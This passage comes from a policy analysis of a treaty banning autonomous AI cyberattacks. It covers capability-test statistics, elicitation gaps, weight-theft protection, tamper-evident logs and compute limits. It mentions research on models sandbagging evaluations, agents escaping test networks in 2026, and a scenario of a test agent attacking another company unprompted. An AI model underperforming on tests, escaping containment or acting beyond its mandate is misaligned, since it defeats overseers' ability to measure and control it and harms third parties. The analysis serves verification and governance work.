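In that exercise, the models got ten tries at each task. The UK institute also first gave Mythos Preview ten runs on its 32-step network, and the model succeeded in three. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent would fail all ten runs about 3 percent of the time.

If a model succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When a model fails all *n* runs, testers can rule out, at 95 percent confidence, any success rate that would make this result less than 5 percent likely. The highest rate they can't rule out is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *R-BED* (2026) gives this formula for trials in which the system under test never fails, where "failure" here would mean a successful attack. The last column of the table shows what a model at that highest rate could do with 100 independent attempts.

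| Result of the test | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 successes in 10 runs | 26 percent | Almost certain |
| 0 in 100 | 3 percent | 95 percent |
| 0 in 299 | 1 percent | 63 percent |
| 0 in 2,995 | 0.1 percent | 10 percent |

A hundred attempts isn't many for an attacker. At $168 each, they would cost about $17,000, and an attacker who uses an agent to target a hundred companies may need to get into only one. At similar prices, a tester's 2,995 runs would cost around half a million dollars. A large developer could afford that, though runs with a less skilled model might cost more, as they did with GPT-6 Astra.

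The calculation assumes that each run has an independent chance of success. But a model that lacks a particular technique may fail a thousand times on one practice network and succeed on its first try on a network where it doesn't need that technique. A failed break-in can also alert the defenders, so a hundred attempts on one well-guarded company would probably achieve less than the table suggests.

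Weak elicitation can mislead testers more than chance variation between runs. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) cites a set of hacking tasks on which Meta reported a 5 percent success rate, which Google's Project Zero raised to 100 percent with straightforward changes to the software around the model. On another set, researchers raised the success rate from 40 percent to 92 percent in five weeks. More runs of the weaker setups would have measured their success rates more precisely without revealing either gap. Models can also underperform on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers trained some models to do so to see whether another team could identify them.

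A single success therefore proves that a model can carry out the attack, but no number of failures proves that it can't. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) cites studies in which public test questions had leaked into models' training data and raised their scores, so a disputed result would need repeating on a new task in case the model had trained on the original.

The parties could make the ability clause workable by defining a model as "able" if it succeeds in more than 1 percent of runs on a specified network, with specified tools and a specified budget. A model that failed all of 299 runs would count as not able. The result would depend on the agreed conditions, as the range of a cruise missile does, and someone with better tools might get the model to succeed more often.

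Even if "able" meant "able with the filter on", a limited test could still miss rare harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a model gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000, testers using a standard set of 313 requests would see no harmful answers 73 percent of the time.

### Keeping a copy from escaping

Inspecting a model is no use if somebody has copied it, so inspectors would also need to know that its weights, or parameters, had stayed in the data centre. The simplest protection is to limit how fast data can leave. If the weights fill a terabyte and the connection carries no more than a megabyte a second, copying them out would take more than 11 days, but users could still receive plenty of text.

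Companies already restrict and monitor access to their models' weights, and OpenAI did so more strictly for Astra. But outsiders have no agreed way to check these protections, and Scher and Thiergart list protection against theft among the measures that need to be started early. An inspector who studied the protections closely enough to approve them would also learn where they were weakest.

### Evidence of an attack

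The use clause would not restrict laboratories, so its inspectors could skip nearly all the checks described above. They would need good evidence after an attack, and someone would have to start collecting most of it beforehand.

| Evidence | What exists now | What is missing | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records, showing the orders, the agent's actions and any human approvals | Companies' own logs | A duty to keep them, and copies that neither the agent nor its owner can alter | Customers' data, or a state's targets |
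| Attribution | Work by security firms and intelligence agencies | A neutral body that rivals would believe | Intelligence sources |
| Incident reports | Mostly voluntary disclosure, and a planned US–China alert channel | A shared definition of an incident and a deadline | The developer's mistakes and its models' skills |
| Exchange of forensic evidence, such as server addresses and copies of malicious code | Sharing between companies and among allies | A duty on the accused state to answer | The victim's weak points |

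An owner could make its usage records trustworthy without publishing them. Each day it would send a neutral body a fingerprint of its logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry. After an attack, it would hand over the logs for the relevant hours, and the body would check that they matched the fingerprint. The owner could still leave things out of the logs, but it couldn't rewrite them undetected after being accused.

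This would work best for companies that sell access to a model. A state attacker could use a few chips outside the system. Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring every running copy of a model is critical to many agreements but difficult, because inspectors would first have to know about every copy. Aarne and Petrie expect that a handful of compromised chips would be enough to break rules on how people run models, but not on a large scale. An attack agent needs so little computing power that chip controls would do almost nothing to enforce the use clause.

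Investigators would then have only the victim's evidence. Even when the developer had full records, as with Australia's Medicare portal, the victim did not learn of the intrusion for nearly three months.

### Four situations

Suppose a company finishes training a general model in March, tests it in May and finds that it can attack a defended network unaided. The company keeps the model on its own servers. It has been in breach of the ability clause since March but could not be sure until May. Outsiders might never find out unless inspectors tested the model, the company reported the result or an employee spoke up. With a register of training runs, inspectors would at least know in March that there was a new model to test. The company has not broken the use clause, so inspectors enforcing that clause would have no reason to visit.

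Suppose the company sells the model behind a filter and a foreign intelligence service steals the weights. If the ban covers what the model can do with the filter off, the company was in breach before the theft. If it covers only what the model can do as released, the company complied, and the breach began when the thief ran the model without the filter. The thief's government would be in breach as soon as it had the system. That government could also improve the model. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) studies several ways an adversary with a fixed computing budget can make a hacking agent stronger.

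A company whose model is stolen still has its own copy, so it will notice the theft only if it spots the transfer. The theft breaks the use clause only if an AI agent carried it out. Otherwise the clause applies from the first attack, and the victims may be unable to tell whose model attacked them.

In the third case, a state agency orders a group of AI agents to shut down a foreign power grid, and the agents choose the steps themselves. The agency broke the ability clause when it acquired the agents, perhaps years earlier. Inspectors with access to the agency might have prevented the attack, but few intelligence agencies would allow that access. The agency breaks the use clause when the agents attack, though lawyers could argue over whether the attack began with the first intrusion or the blackout.

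Everyone would know about the blackout within minutes, but the grid's owners might need weeks or months to identify the agency responsible. They would still have to show that the attack ran without an officer approving each step, because the use clause covers only attacks without that approval.

In the last situation, which OpenAI faced in July 2026, a developer tests an agent on a practice network, and the agent breaks out and attacks another company unprompted. The attack proves that the agent has the ability, so the developer has been in breach of the ability clause since the agent gained it. As in the Hugging Face case, probably nobody has broken the use clause as drafted, though the added words about "allowing" an attack would make the developer responsible. The developer could know within minutes if it monitored the test live. The victim might find the intruder first, but would need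 the developer's help to learn that nobody had ordered the attack.

A ban on the ability could make developers less likely to help with checks, since a developer that reported an incident could lose its model. Promising to let developers keep their models would encourage honest reports but weaken the ban.

### Limits between the two clauses

Several rules would apply at a stage between the ability clause and the use clause. A limit on training applies earlier than either, before a model has the ability. It uses the size of the training run as a proxy for danger, much as the missile treaties used features that the other side could see.

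Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check a limit on training compute without reading anyone's code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still answer users' questions, but they couldn't easily combine for a large training run. However, each group could still run a finished attack agent. A training limit would also cover large models that are of no interest to hackers, but not small ones trained extensively on hacking. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments will have to lower any limit over time, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power.

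The other three rules would treat the four situations quite differently.

| Rule | Model kept in a laboratory | Stolen weights | Agents sent at a power grid | Unprompted attack during a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No testing on other people's live systems | No breach | No breach | No breach, as this isn't a test | Breach, if the rule covers accidents |
| No release of models above a tested level of skill | No breach | No breach by the developer | No breach | No breach |
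| No running of such models without safeguards, except under licence | No breach while the safeguards are on | Breach by the thief | Breach, unless the agency has a licence | Breach, unless the test has a licence |

A ban on live testing is the easiest of these for a company to follow. Inspectors would check whether the practice network had any outside connection, which is simpler than measuring a model's skill. The ban would still have been hard to follow in 2026, when agents got out of OpenAI's tests and a configuration error let models reach parts of the UK institute's own systems.

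A limit on release would matter most for open-weight models. Their release is public, so nobody would need to hunt for violations. Outsiders could download the model, remove its refusals and test it without asking the developer for access. By then, however, other people would have copies that no government could recall. The rule would therefore need a test before publication, and the developer would have an incentive to run a weak one. Anyone could rerun the test later with better tools, so a developer that cheated would risk exposure.

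The rule on safeguards comes closest to what OpenAI and Anthropic already do. It would let defenders and evaluators work with unfiltered models under licence, and each licence would record who held it and why. To make the rule checkable, the developer would have to log every time somebody switched the safeguards off. A processor attached to the chip could one day block a listed model from running without its filter, but that hardware doesn't exist yet.

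Scher and Thiergart also suggest training models to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, though it may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. This training would give some protection against a thief who didn't know how to retrain the model, but it wouldn't stop a state agency that trained its own model without such safeguards.
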